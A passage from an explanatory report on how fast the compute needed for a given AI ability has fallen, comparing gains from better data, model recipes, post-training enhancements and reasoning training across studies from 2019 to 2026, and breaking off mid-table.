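Byrnes tried to quantify the split in February 2026. He used nanochat, a small open model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training nanochat cost about $73, while training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000, or roughly 600 times as much. Byrnes suggested the following breakdown.

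| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better use of the hardware | 2.5 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Better data | 8 |
| All four multiplied | 600 |

Only the last two sources reduce the number of operations. Together they give a 40-fold saving over seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. But only the total cost is known, and Byrnes chose the four factors as a plausible way to reach it. He says he has never trained a language model. He gives data the largest factor because GPT-2 learned from web pages linked on Reddit, while nanochat learned from FineWeb-Edu, whose developers selected the text far more carefully.

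Several readers thought Byrnes gave too little credit to algorithms. One listed many recent innovations that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including the optimizer Muon, which the reader estimated gave about a 2-fold gain on its own. A member of Gundlach's team replied that these fell outside their study, which covers progress only up to the first half of 2023. Byrnes nevertheless raised his estimate of the gain from learning algorithms since 2018, excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla scaling rule, to just under 10-fold. His earlier estimate was 3- to 5-fold.

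The same reader compared three families of models on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages. Gopher matched the scores of Cerebras-GPT and Pythia with about a tenth of the compute, although it was two years older. The reader took this as evidence that DeepMind had better methods. Byrnes answered that data could explain the result equally well, since Gopher's training data included 2.1 terabytes of books, about 20 times as much as the dataset used for the other two. Determining which explanation is right would require an experiment that swaps the datasets.

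### Old models on new data, and new models on old data

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, and Jerry Han ran a larger version of the test Millidge had proposed. They chose a public model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes, which start with GPT-2 and end with OLMo-2, cover the network design, optimizer, initial parameter values, learning-rate schedule and other settings. Patel and Han then trained models on combinations of recipes and collections, using between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP per run.

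The first collection, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked and upvoted. The last, UltraFineWeb, draws on scrapes of the whole web. Its developers filtered the text with a classifier they had trained to predict which pages would improve a model.

Patel and Han compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten relatively easy benchmarks that mostly consist of multiple-choice questions. They didn't compare losses because the models had been trained on different kinds of text. They repeated runs with different random starting points because benchmark scores are noisier than losses. The table shows the gains they found at 10¹⁹ FLOP and the rates these imply.

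| Source of the gain | Gain over six years | Annual factor | Halvings of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 12.0 | 1.51 | 3.6 |
| Model recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 | 1.9 |
| Data and recipe, multiplied | 44 | 1.88 | 5.5 |
| Data and recipe, from the reported joint rate | 15 | 1.57 | 3.9 |

Patel and Han say that data brought 3.24 times as much of the gain as models, which is the 12.0-fold gain from data divided by the 3.7-fold gain from models. The difference is smaller when counted in halvings, where data accounts for about two-thirds of the two separate gains combined.

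The combined rate of 1.57-fold a year corresponds to a halving time of about 18 months, much longer than the 8 months that Ho and colleagues estimated. The two results don't necessarily conflict. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the earlier progress to the transformer and Chinchilla scaling. Patel and Han start with GPT-2, which is already a transformer, and stay at a scale where Chinchilla scaling saves very little.

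### Is the combined gain 44-fold or 15-fold?

According to Patel and Han, the gains from data and models are mostly independent, so a better recipe doesn't need a particular dataset to be useful. They base this on a linear model that predicts each score as the sum of a recipe effect and a data effect, and that explains 88% of the variation in scores.

If the gains were fully independent, they should multiply to about 44-fold, but the joint rate of 1.57-fold a year gives only 15-fold after six years. Patel and Han note that the joint rate isn't the product of the separate rates, but the gap still weakens their claim of independence.

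Additive effects can explain most of the variation in scores even when the gains overlap a lot. Suppose, for example, that new data alone is worth 12-fold, a new recipe alone 3.7-fold, and both together 15-fold, and that scores rise by a fixed amount each time compute doubles. In this two-by-two grid, adding separate effects for data and recipe explains 94% of the variation. So explaining 88% of the variation this way is no evidence that the combined gain is close to 44-fold, the product of the two separate gains.

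In the same example, the new recipe cuts compute 3.7-fold on the old data but only 1.25-fold (15/12) on the new data. The new data cuts compute 12-fold with the old recipe and about 4-fold with the new one. Averaging over the two orders in which the changes can be made, as Shapley values do, attributes 72% of the gain to data and 28% to the recipe. How much a better recipe saves therefore depends heavily on the data a developer already has.

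The gains may overlap less than this suggests. Part of the gap could come from noise in the scores, or from scores leveling off as models near the top of an easy test. A trend fitted to all the years can also differ from a comparison of only the first and last. Until someone explains the difference, 15-fold is the safer figure for the total.

### Do large models need clean data?

Patel and Han think research on models contributed mainly by making larger training runs possible. As networks and clusters of chips grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or become very slow. Many innovations, including mixture of experts and FlashAttention, let training grow larger before it runs into these problems. A run of 10¹⁹ FLOP is too small to come near that point, so their experiment captures little or none of the benefit of such innovations. They warn against concluding from it that research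 on models mattered little.

They also expect careful filtering to matter less for large models. A small model can store only so much, so developers must choose its text carefully, while a large one may be able to learn from mediocre text without losing anything more useful. Strict filtering also leaves less text to train on. The DCLM-Baseline collection, for instance, keeps 3.8 trillion tokens, about 1% of Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages). At Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, training a trillion-parameter model would take more than five passes through that text. Patel and Han say that leading models train on up to 100 times more text than Chinchilla's ratio, because smaller models trained for longer are cheaper to run.

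In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested whether large models need filtered training data. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, made five filtered versions of it, and trained models of different sizes on the original sample and each filtered version, often with many passes over the text. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, learned better from most of the filtered versions than from the original. Models with at least 330 million parameters had the lowest loss on the unfiltered sample when trained for long enough.

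Mohri and colleagues then expanded the sample with junk documents whose words were in random order. A model with 330 million parameters eventually benefited from these documents, except when they outnumbered the normal text eight to one. The researchers expected it to benefit even then with longer training. A scrambled sentence about Paris still puts "Paris" near "France", so the model may learn something from it.

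Mohri and colleagues' results support Patel and Han on the direction of the effect, but filters could keep helping up to very large scales. Mohri and colleagues estimate that an unfiltered 240-trillion-token collection may start to beat a standard filtered version at 10³⁰ FLOP, more than a million times Chinchilla's training compute. Below that, a developer with the whole collection would still benefit from filtering it.

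Other experiments found that filtering helps at larger scales than Patel and Han's. *FLUX* (2026) presents a new way to select web text. In its developers' tests with models of about 3 billion parameters, reaching an average score of 50.48% took 1.227 × 10²¹ FLOP with DCLM data and 8.044 × 10²⁰ FLOP with FLUX data. That is a 1.5-fold gain from data alone, in runs that used about 100 times the compute of Patel and Han's largest. It equals about a year of data progress at the rate Patel and Han measured, although developers' tests of their own products tend to be favourable.

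*Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports that German-language models did better when trained many times on a small, strictly filtered collection than when trained on a steady supply of new, randomly chosen text. The advantage lasted well beyond four passes, the point at which earlier research had found diminishing returns. Results from a one-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens of the filtered text suggested that larger models might tolerate even more repetition.

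Patel and Han's experiment may also understate the value of data. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ FLOP is enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens, which is less text than even OpenWebText contains. The experiment could therefore measure the benefit of better text but not of more text, which large models need. It didn't test synthetic data either.

Results from leading companies don't separate the two causes. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) gives its models' losses on a fixed set of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then by 0.156 a year. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute. It doesn't say how much of the research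 concerned data, and more or better code in the training text could lower this loss without a change in model design.

### What people can save when the data stays the same

Public speedruns, in which people compete to train a model fastest, show what developers can save without better data. In the NanoGPT speedrun, competitors train a model with 124 million active parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on a filtered web collection called FineWeb. The winner is the one whose model reaches a loss of 3.28 on held-out text in the shortest time on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The list of records on Ecosyste.ms, a software catalogue, begins with a time of 45 minutes on 28 May 2024.

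By June 2026, the record had fallen to 77.34 seconds, according to an X post collected on Backlist's *@ypwang61* page (2026). That is 35 times faster than the first record, an improvement of almost 6-fold a year. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, estimated that people spent about 16 hours on each 1% speed-up, the AI news site The Decoder reported in July 2026. METR considers the figure very uncertain. If it is roughly right, the 33-fold speed-up METR counted over 82 records took some 5,600 hours.

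The first records brought larger improvements than later ones. A reader of Byrnes's essay analysed the series with statistical software and shared an AI-written summary of the results. According to the summary, the early gains came from Muon and a more standard network design, and the clearest break in the series came at the twelfth record, when entrants adopted FlexAttention, a faster way to compute attention.

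More recent gains came from many small changes. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025) gives rough estimates of the time saved by 16 of them. The ten it classes as machine learning saved about 19 seconds in total, and the six it classes as engineering saved about 9. Changing how far back the model looks during training and varying the batch size within a run saved the most, at about 4 seconds each. Aligning the training text with the starts of documents and switching to FlashAttention 3 saved about 3 seconds each.

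These times can't stand in for training compute. The time a run takes is

time = FLOP / (peak speed of the chips × share of that speed in use)

FlashAttention 3 and faster data loading let the chips do more operations per second but don't reduce the number of operations. The same is true of wider use of bfloat16, a compact number format, although it appears under machine learning in the list. Byrnes mentions that speedrunners once gained 9% by installing a newer version of PyTorch. If entrants had gone from using 30% of the chips' speed to using 60%, the 35-fold speed-up would correspond to a 17-fold saving in operations.

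Even a 17-fold gain in two years would be far more than the 3.7-fold gain that Patel and Han found for model recipes over six years. Speedrunners tune everything for one small model, one dataset and one kind of chip, and they can use tricks that would fail in a larger model. The recipes in Patel and Han's experiment had to work more generally. Their 3.7-fold figure therefore measures how much published recipes helped a small model, and tuning specifically for that scale could probably have saved more. Speedrunners also made their gains on modern, filtered text, so model design can still bring substantial savings when the data is already good.

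## How much training compute are prompting, tools and reasoning training worth?

Most techniques that developers apply after a model's main training run have raised scores on particular tests about as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would have. The extra training that produced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was worth roughly a 10-fold increase in compute on mathematics and science tests. Both figures are rough and vary widely from test to test, and nobody has turned them into a reliable annual rate.

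Pre-training is the main training run. Everything applied afterwards, from a better-worded prompt to months of further training, is a post-training enhancement. The perplexity-based estimates exclude these enhancements.

### From points on a test to units of compute

Davidson and colleagues estimated how much training compute each enhancement was worth from results other researchers had published by 2023, without running experiments of their own. Where possible, they compared a small model that had the enhancement with a larger model that lacked it and scored lower. The ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's is then a lower bound on the gain. Where no such pair existed, they fitted a curve of scores against compute and estimated the gain from it.

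Two methods of checking answers to mathematics problems illustrate both approaches. Cobbe and colleagues (2021) had a language model write 100 solutions to each problem. They fine-tuned a copy of the model (trained it further on a small, specialised dataset) to judge how likely each solution was to be correct, and submitted the solution that this copy, called a verifier, rated highest. With a verifier, a 6-billion-parameter model beat a 175-billion-parameter model that had learned only to write solutions. Both had trained on 300 billion tokens, so the ratio of their training compute equals the ratio of their sizes. Davidson and colleagues put this ratio at 26, although 175 divided by 6 is 29. Because the smaller model did better, the verifier was worth more than a 26-fold increase in training compute.

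Lightman and colleagues (2023) then built a better verifier. The old kind learned only from whether the final answer was right, so it was rewarded for approving solutions that were correct by luck. For the new one, people marked every step of the reasoning. Here Davidson and colleagues had to use a curve:

1. The new verifier raised the share of problems solved by about 8 percentage points.
2. With the old kind of verifier, a model pre-trained with roughly 200 times more compute solved 72% of the problems, compared with 52% for the smaller model. A 200-fold increase in compute was therefore worth 20 points.
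3. If every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, 8 points require 200^(8/20) times as much compute, or about 8 times.

The same calculation works for any technique. If it adds g points, and ten times the compute would add s points, then

compute-equivalent gain = 10^(g/s)

Because the points are in the exponent, a small error in them changes the estimated gain a lot. If the new verifier had added 10 points instead of 8, the gain would have been 14-fold, and with 6 points it would have been 5-fold. The line is also based on just two models.

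The new verifier took very little compute to train. It trained twice on 800,000 marked steps of about 50 tokens each, or about 80 million tokens in total. That is about 0.001% of the 10 trillion tokens that Davidson and colleagues guess GPT-4 was trained on. But a count of compute leaves out the human labour of marking the steps, which would have taken more than 1,100 hours at five seconds a step.

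### Five kinds of enhancement

Davidson and colleagues sort the techniques into five kinds:

- Tool use gives a model access to something like a calculator or a web browser.
- Prompting changes the text that the model receives.
- Scaffolding is a program around the model that splits up a task, stores notes and feeds results back in.
- Solution choice means generating several answers and picking one.
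- Data enhancements supply better material for fine-tuning.

The table gives examples of each, with fine-tuning compute as a share of pre-training compute and running compute as a multiple of what the model needed before.

| Kind | Example | Gain | Fine-tuning compute | Running compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Toolformer, fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; none in translation | 0.1% | 1 |
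| Tool use | Looking up similar passages in a database | Over 43 on one text collection; almost none on two others | Under 3.3% | Under 1.1 |
| Prompting | Putting solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language test; about 2 on two others | None | 5 to 50 |
| Prompting | Chain of thought, which prompts the model to reason in steps | About 9 on several tests | None | Up to 10 |
| Scaffolding | LATS, which explores many possible actions and learns from failures | Over 10 in programming | None | About 80 |
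| Solution choice | Cobbe and colleagues' verifier | Over 26 in mathematics | 0.05% | 200 |
| Solution choice | Six techniques added to AlphaCode, a programming system | About 6 in programming | 0.45% | Under 2 |
| Data | Minerva, fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on easier tests; over 67 on harder ones | 10% | 1 |
| Data | Orca, fine-tuned on larger models' explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | 1 |
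| Data | Fine-tuning on puzzles the model wrote and solved itself | Over 22 in programming | 0.04% | 1 |

Most of the gains are equivalent to more than a 5-fold increase in training compute, and many to more than a 20-fold increase. In a 2026 list of estimates, Epoch AI gives the usual range for a single technique as 5- to 30-fold. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training.

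These results are for GPT-3, PaLM and other models from 2020 to 2023. Developers have since built many of the techniques into their models, so the same technique would probably add less today. A model that already reasons in steps gains little from a prompt that tells it to. Orca's gain comes from distillation, so it does not help build a better leading model.

### Cheap to train, expensive to run

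Several of the largest gains shift compute from training to use. The verifier system uses 200 times its small model's usual compute on each problem, because it generates 100 solutions and then rates them all. The larger model it beats uses about 26 times the small model's compute. The verifier therefore saves a great deal of training compute but uses roughly eight times as much compute per answer as the larger model.

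For a system with few users, the verifier saves more compute in training than it adds in running. With solutions of about 200 tokens, the extra running compute would cancel out the training saving after around 700 million problems.

AlphaCode shows the same tradeoff between training compute and inference compute on a larger scale. A version with about 300 million parameters that generated a million candidate programs per problem outperformed a 9-billion-parameter version that generated a thousand. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the larger model took 100 times as much compute to train, so generating a thousand times more samples replaced at least a 100-fold increase in training compute. A compute-equivalent gain measures the training compute a technique replaces but leaves out the inference compute it adds. Two techniques can both have a gain of 26 even if one adds no inference compute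 and the other multiplies the compute needed for every answer by 200.

### The same technique at different prices

The gain from chain of thought depends heavily on which models are compared. The 9-fold figure comes from the data behind the table, where a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM improved more from chain of thought than from an increase to 540 billion parameters. But the larger version was trained on too little text for its size, as models designed before Chinchilla often were, and this made chain of thought look better by comparison.

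Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with Anthropic models that were probably better trained. On seven of eight tests, the gain was only 1.2- to 2-fold. The tests also involved less mathematics, where chain of thought helps most, so undertraining may not explain the whole drop. On the eighth test, a set of algebra problems, chain of thought raised the largest model's score by more than 10 points, but the formula gave a gain of 0.05, which would imply that it did harm. The formula failed because the largest model scored lower than a smaller one when neither used chain of thought, so the curve sloped downward.

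The formula also breaks down when the curve is nearly flat, because as s approaches zero, even a small improvement appears to be worth an enormous amount of compute. Using curves fitted for Minerva, Davidson and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning was worth a 5-fold increase in training compute on a test of school mathematics but a 1,700-fold increase on a harder one. Taking the most common of many sampled answers raised the second figure to 1.2 million. They consider some of these results implausibly high. The figures for the harder test mostly reflect how little the older models gained from scale on it.

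For some tasks, no amount of extra training compute can match the gain from a scaffold or tool. A language model without a scaffold can only produce text, so it cannot operate laboratory equipment or play Minecraft. Davidson and colleagues therefore gave no figure for most of the scaffolds they reviewed. They suggest comparing scaffolds with each other instead, but had little data for doing so. Tools for looking things up pose a similar problem, since training on old text cannot teach a model about later events.

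The estimated gain also depends on what the test measures. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions, first on human examples and then on human ratings of its answers. Measured by human preferences, the two steps together were worth a more than 3,900-fold increase in training compute, but the second step had trained the model to satisfy those same preferences. On many standard language tests, InstructGPT was no better than GPT-3.

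Researchers can choose which tests to publish, and they have more reason to include a comparison with larger models when it makes their technique look good. Davidson and colleagues also kept the highest gain they found on each test unless they had a specific reason to reject it. Both choices bias the published range upwards, but many of the figures are lower bounds, which biases it downwards.

### Gains that don't multiply

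Davidson and colleagues doubt that gains multiply when techniques for the same task are combined, but they found few papers that tested such techniques both separately and together.

AlphaCode's developers did add their techniques one at a time. With a 1-billion-parameter model and 1,000 candidate programs per problem, the share of problems solved changed as follows.

| Technique added | Problems solved |
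|---|---|
| None | 6.7% |
| Extra training on filling in missing text | 6.6% |
| Tempering, which adjusts how confident the model is | 7.7% |
| Problem tags and difficulty ratings | 6.8% |
| Labels for correct and incorrect solutions | 10.6% |
| A training method that concentrates on solutions the model finds likely | 12.4% |
| Grouping similar programs before choosing | 12.2% |

Two of the six additions accounted for most of the improvement, and three lowered the score slightly, perhaps by chance. All six together were worth about a 6-fold increase in training compute, because a 300-million-parameter model with all of them solved 7.5% of the problems, more than the larger model solved with none.

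### Reasoning models

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first widely known reasoning model. Developers of such models fine-tune a language model on worked examples of reasoning and then use reinforcement learning. The model tries many problems, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely.

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed to match o1. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and pre-training compute of OpenAI's GPT models. They then read off the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score and divided it by GPT-4o's compute.

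On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level multiple-choice science questions, the gain was about 9-fold for o1 at its highest effort setting. Ho and Berg repeated the calculation for other OpenAI reasoning models and for two tests of school competition mathematics, the hardest level of MATH and a mock AIME. They also compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their central estimate is a 10-fold gain, with a range from 1-fold (no gain) to 100-fold. They think the reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than the models they were built on.

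Ho and Berg suggest that reasoning may have been a larger advance than the transformer, at least on these tests. That is true if the transformer was worth about a 7-fold increase in training compute, as Ho and colleagues estimated, but not if it was worth several hundred-fold, as Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated.

The estimates depend on uncertain assumptions. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which model was used as the starting point for o3, the successor to o1. The comparison of Claude models treats Claude 3.7 Sonnet as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, although Anthropic may have improved it in other ways. Newer GPT models had better pre-training methods as well as more compute, but the curve is fitted as if compute caused the whole improvement. This makes the curve too steep and the gain from reasoning training look too small.

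The amount of training compute that a score improvement is equivalent to depends heavily on how fast scores rise with compute. Across models from many developers, Epoch AI found that GPQA Diamond scores rise by about 12 points for every tenfold increase in training compute above 10²⁴ FLOP. At that rate, a 24-point improvement is equivalent to using 100 times as much training compute. If scores rose by 16 points per tenfold increase instead, the same improvement would be equivalent to using about 32 times as much.

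### Where reasoning helps less

Reasoning training brought essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks on which Ho and Berg could compare models with and without it, but it added more than 5 percentage points on most of the others. Scores barely improved on some tests, including GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photograph was taken, and a test of creative fiction. OpenAI reportedly found little improvement in personal writing and editing from o1-preview, an early version of o1.

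Ho and Berg suspect that reasoning helps most where a program can check the answer, because the check provides a clear signal to train on. Companies have also worked particularly hard on mathematics and programming. But several reasoning models also beat GPT-4.5, a larger model known for its writing, on a test of creative open-ended answers.

The 10% figure probably understates how often reasoning fails to help in practice, because benchmarks mostly consist of questions with definite answers that are easy to mark, and reasoning models do best on those.

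### Better training or longer answers?

Reasoning models score higher partly because of their extra training and partly because they write much longer answers. A developer pays for the training once but pays to generate the longer answers every time someone uses the model.

Ho and Berg tried to separate the effect of training from that of longer reasoning using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without "extended thinking", a long stretch of reasoning before the answer. They attributed the model's gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extended thinking off to training, and the further gain with it on to the length of the reasoning. The two gains were about equal. An even split of a 10-fold gain gives each a factor of about 3.2.

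However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet generates two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even with extended thinking off, so some of the gain attributed to training comes from longer answers. Extended thinking multiplies the length by another 10 to 20.

A fairer comparison holds answer length constant by fitting a line to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores at different lengths and extending it down to the length of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. The difference between the two models at that length is due to training, and the rest of the improvement comes from longer answers. Epoch AI's data give the following split, in percentage points.

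| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

By this measure, longer answers accounted for most of the improvement on all three tests. The exact shares depend on the shape of the line, since a straight line can't continue to 100%. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet was built on a better pre-trained model, even the small gain at equal length would come partly from that model.

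The table still doesn't show that training mattered little. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to make good use of a long answer, so the original model might have gained much less from the same number of tokens. Part of the improvement therefore depends on both training and answer length, and can't be assigned to either alone. Measuring that part would require letting the original model write equally long answers and scoring them.

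Controlled experiments on small models suggest that the value of reasoning training also depends on the model's earlier training. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning added only modestly to models whose pre-training had already covered much of the task. It helped most in models with limited exposure to difficult problems. Their success rate on problems of 15 to 20 steps rose by more than 22 percentage points, with a problem counted as solved if at least one of 128 attempts was correct.

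*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) varied pre-training compute from 6.5 × 10¹⁶ to 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and then fine-tuned the models on puzzles. Fine-tuning on the answers alone raised the success rate on a first attempt at every scale, but when models had 16 attempts, the benefit shrank as the models grew. Fine-tuning on reasoning followed by the answer gave better results over 16 attempts, especially on harder puzzles. So the apparent value of the same fine-tuning can rise or fall with scale, depending on how many attempts the test allows. These models are tiny by commercial standards, and the paper does not convert its results into compute-equivalent gains.

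### Why there is no reliable annual rate

To calculate a rate of progress rather than the gain from one technique, researchers would need to apply each year's best enhancements to the same model and measure how the total gain grows. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues proposed tracking this. In February 2026, Ho wrote in his essay for Epoch AI that companies still publish too little about their post-training compute to establish a trend. The essay lists only three estimates for post-training: Davidson and colleagues' survey, Ho's work with Berg, and an informal figure from Anthropic. Ho's best guess of 10-fold a year covers pre-training and post-training together.

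The missing compute figures matter because reasoning training soon stopped being a negligible expense. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* cites an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek spent only about $1 million on reinforcement learning for its reasoning model R1, while leading companies often spent tens of millions on pre-training a model. OpenAI increased its compute for reasoning training roughly tenfold between o1 and o3, according to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*.

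Some of the later improvement therefore came from using more compute. If reasoning training gives a 10-fold gain and adds 2% to the total compute, the net gain is still almost 10-fold. If it takes as much compute as pre-training, the total doubles and the net gain is only 5-fold. Without knowing how much compute reasoning training used, outsiders can't separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute.

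A rate measured in the first years of reasoning models would also be a poor guide to later years. Epoch AI calculated in 2025 that if the compute used for reasoning training kept growing tenfold every few months, it could catch up with that of the largest training runs in perhaps a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, which was rising about fourfold a year in 2025.

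Anthropic's informal figure is a 3-fold gain a year. It appears in a footnote to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which sets out the safety measures the company planned to take as its models became more capable. Anthropic wanted to define a dramatic acceleration in AI research, so it first estimated the normal growth of effective compute from 2018 to 2024:

4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35-fold a year

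The factors stand for physical compute, algorithmic efficiency and post-training enhancements. Anthropic cited published estimates for the first two but called the third an "informal estimate" and gave no source or reasoning for it. Ho doubts that the company meant this third number to be taken seriously.

The guessed factor of 3 still raised the threshold substantially. Anthropic defined dramatic acceleration as two years of normal progress in one year. With normal growth of 35-fold a year, that is 35², which Anthropic rounded to 1,000-fold. Without the factor of 3, normal growth would have been about 12-fold a year and the threshold about 140-fold.

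Elsewhere in the same policy, Anthropic acknowledged that it had no metric for the effect of fine-tuning and similar improvements, so it would consider new tests of a model whenever six months' worth of these improvements had accumulated. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept that rule for the same reason.

A 3-fold annual gain isn't implausible, since one new technique worth a 10-fold gain every two years would produce it if the techniques didn't overlap. But nobody has measured how often such techniques arrive or how much they overlap. The example of normal progress in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) multiplies a 3-fold increase in compute by a 3-fold improvement in algorithmic efficiency, with no separate factor for post-training.

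## How fast has the compute needed for a given ability fallen since 2023?

Most estimates for language models released since 2023 are that the compute needed for a given ability has fallen between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. This looks faster than the rate from 2012 to 2023, when the compute needed for a given perplexity fell about 3-fold a year. But the newer estimates include some gains from reasoning training and other post-training enhancements, and several depend on a handful of models. In February 2026 Anson Ho, who had co-written two of the main studies, guessed in an essay for Epoch AI that the rate was about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that it was between 2-fold and 50-fold.

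### Tests that wear out

Perplexity served as a measure for a decade, but benchmarks of more practical abilities often stop being useful within a year or two, because very weak models all get similar scores, as do very strong ones. GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much better. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, an older test of identifying what pronouns refer to.

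In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues got round this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using the formula

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is a model's ability (not compute), D is a benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. To fix the scale, the researchers set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1.

On this scale GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula predicts scores of 83% and 93% on WinoGrande. On an imaginary harder benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 3, they would score 6% and 61%. The same gap in ability therefore produces a difference of 10 points on WinoGrande and 55 on the harder benchmark.

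Ho and colleagues left out models with three or fewer benchmark scores and used only data from 2023 onwards, because earlier results are sparse. The ability of the best available model rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. When they repeated the fit 100 times, dropping some of the benchmarks at random each time, the median estimate was 0.54 units a year.

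### From ability to compute

Developers also used more training compute each year, so only part of the rise came from better methods and data. To separate the two, Ho and colleagues assumed that

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the developer's methods and data. Their main estimate takes three steps:

1. They estimated k from families of models that Meta had trained with the same recipe at different sizes. Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 had enough data, with four models each, and the average k was 0.168. Ten times as much compute therefore adds 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39 units of ability.
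2. They used this k to calculate b for other models. Among models that set records for ability, leaving out those known to be distilled, b rose by 0.297 units a year.
3. They calculated how much extra compute would have brought the same improvement. The answer is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6-fold a year.

Better methods and data thus account for slightly more than half of the yearly rise in ability.

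The estimate's weak point is k, which comes from just 12 models. Estimating k from the Llama models alone gives a 5-fold annual reduction in compute (95% interval 2 to 10), while Llama 2 gives 4-fold (1 to 10) and Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold (7 to 50). A low k raises the estimate because more of the improvement is attributed to better methods and each unit of improvement is equivalent to more compute. Ho and colleagues couldn't explain why the Llama 3.1 models gained so little from compute. They trust that family less but had no strong reason to exclude it.

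They also estimated k from a wider range of models in two ways. First, they fitted a line to ability and compute for all models with known training compute, which gave a k of 0.22 and a 2.7-fold fall in the compute needed each year (1.1 to 6.5). This is probably too slow, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so some of the benefit of the methods is counted as a benefit of compute. Second, they fitted compute and release date together, which gave a 20-fold fall each year (7 to 40), although it is hard to separate the effects of two things that grew together with a regression.

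These two 95% intervals don't overlap. Each accounts for noise within a single method but not for uncertainty about which method to use.

As a more direct check, Ho and colleagues sorted models into overlapping bands of ability, each 0.3 units wide. In each band with at least three models that had set records for low compute, they fitted a line through those models. Across the ten bands, the compute needed fell between 2-fold and 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. The rate was 300-fold in the band from 1.3 to 1.6 but 10-fold in the band from 1.4 to 1.7, although the two share two-thirds of their range.

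The main formula also assumes that extra compute helps equally under old and new methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that models of this kind are wrong because most algorithmic progress has favoured large training runs. In that case k would have risen, and the 6-fold rate would overstate the gain for small runs or understate it for large ones. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but didn't have enough data to test it.

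### Lines through the cheapest models

Aaron Scher, who wrote the analysis for MIRI, thinks the direct approach deserves more weight because it uses more models than the 12 behind the main Rosetta Stone estimate and needs fewer assumptions. He measures ability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten widely used benchmarks, and takes most of his compute figures from Epoch AI. For each score from 5 to 65, in steps of 5, he took the models that had reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model and fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute.

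Each level is a minimum score, so one very efficient model can set the record at several levels. Twelve of the 13 levels had at least two record-holders. The median rate was 16-fold a year, and rates ranged from 2-fold at level 50 to 30,000-fold at level 45.

Scher also averaged the slopes, giving more weight to levels he thought had better data. The average was 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or 57-fold, which he rounds to 60. Leaving out level 45 and keeping his other weights lowers the average to about 25-fold a year.

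His overall guess, which takes other people's estimates into account, is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. It covers roughly the two years before December 2025 and the year after.

Scher checked the trend against two models from Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months later, took about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP and did better on the tests. That is an 11-fold reduction, or about 47-fold a year. But the two models came from the same company, and he chose them partly because each was unusually efficient when it came out.

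### How three models can give almost any rate

An invented example shows why such slopes are fragile. Suppose three models reach the same ability, each with less compute than the one before.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
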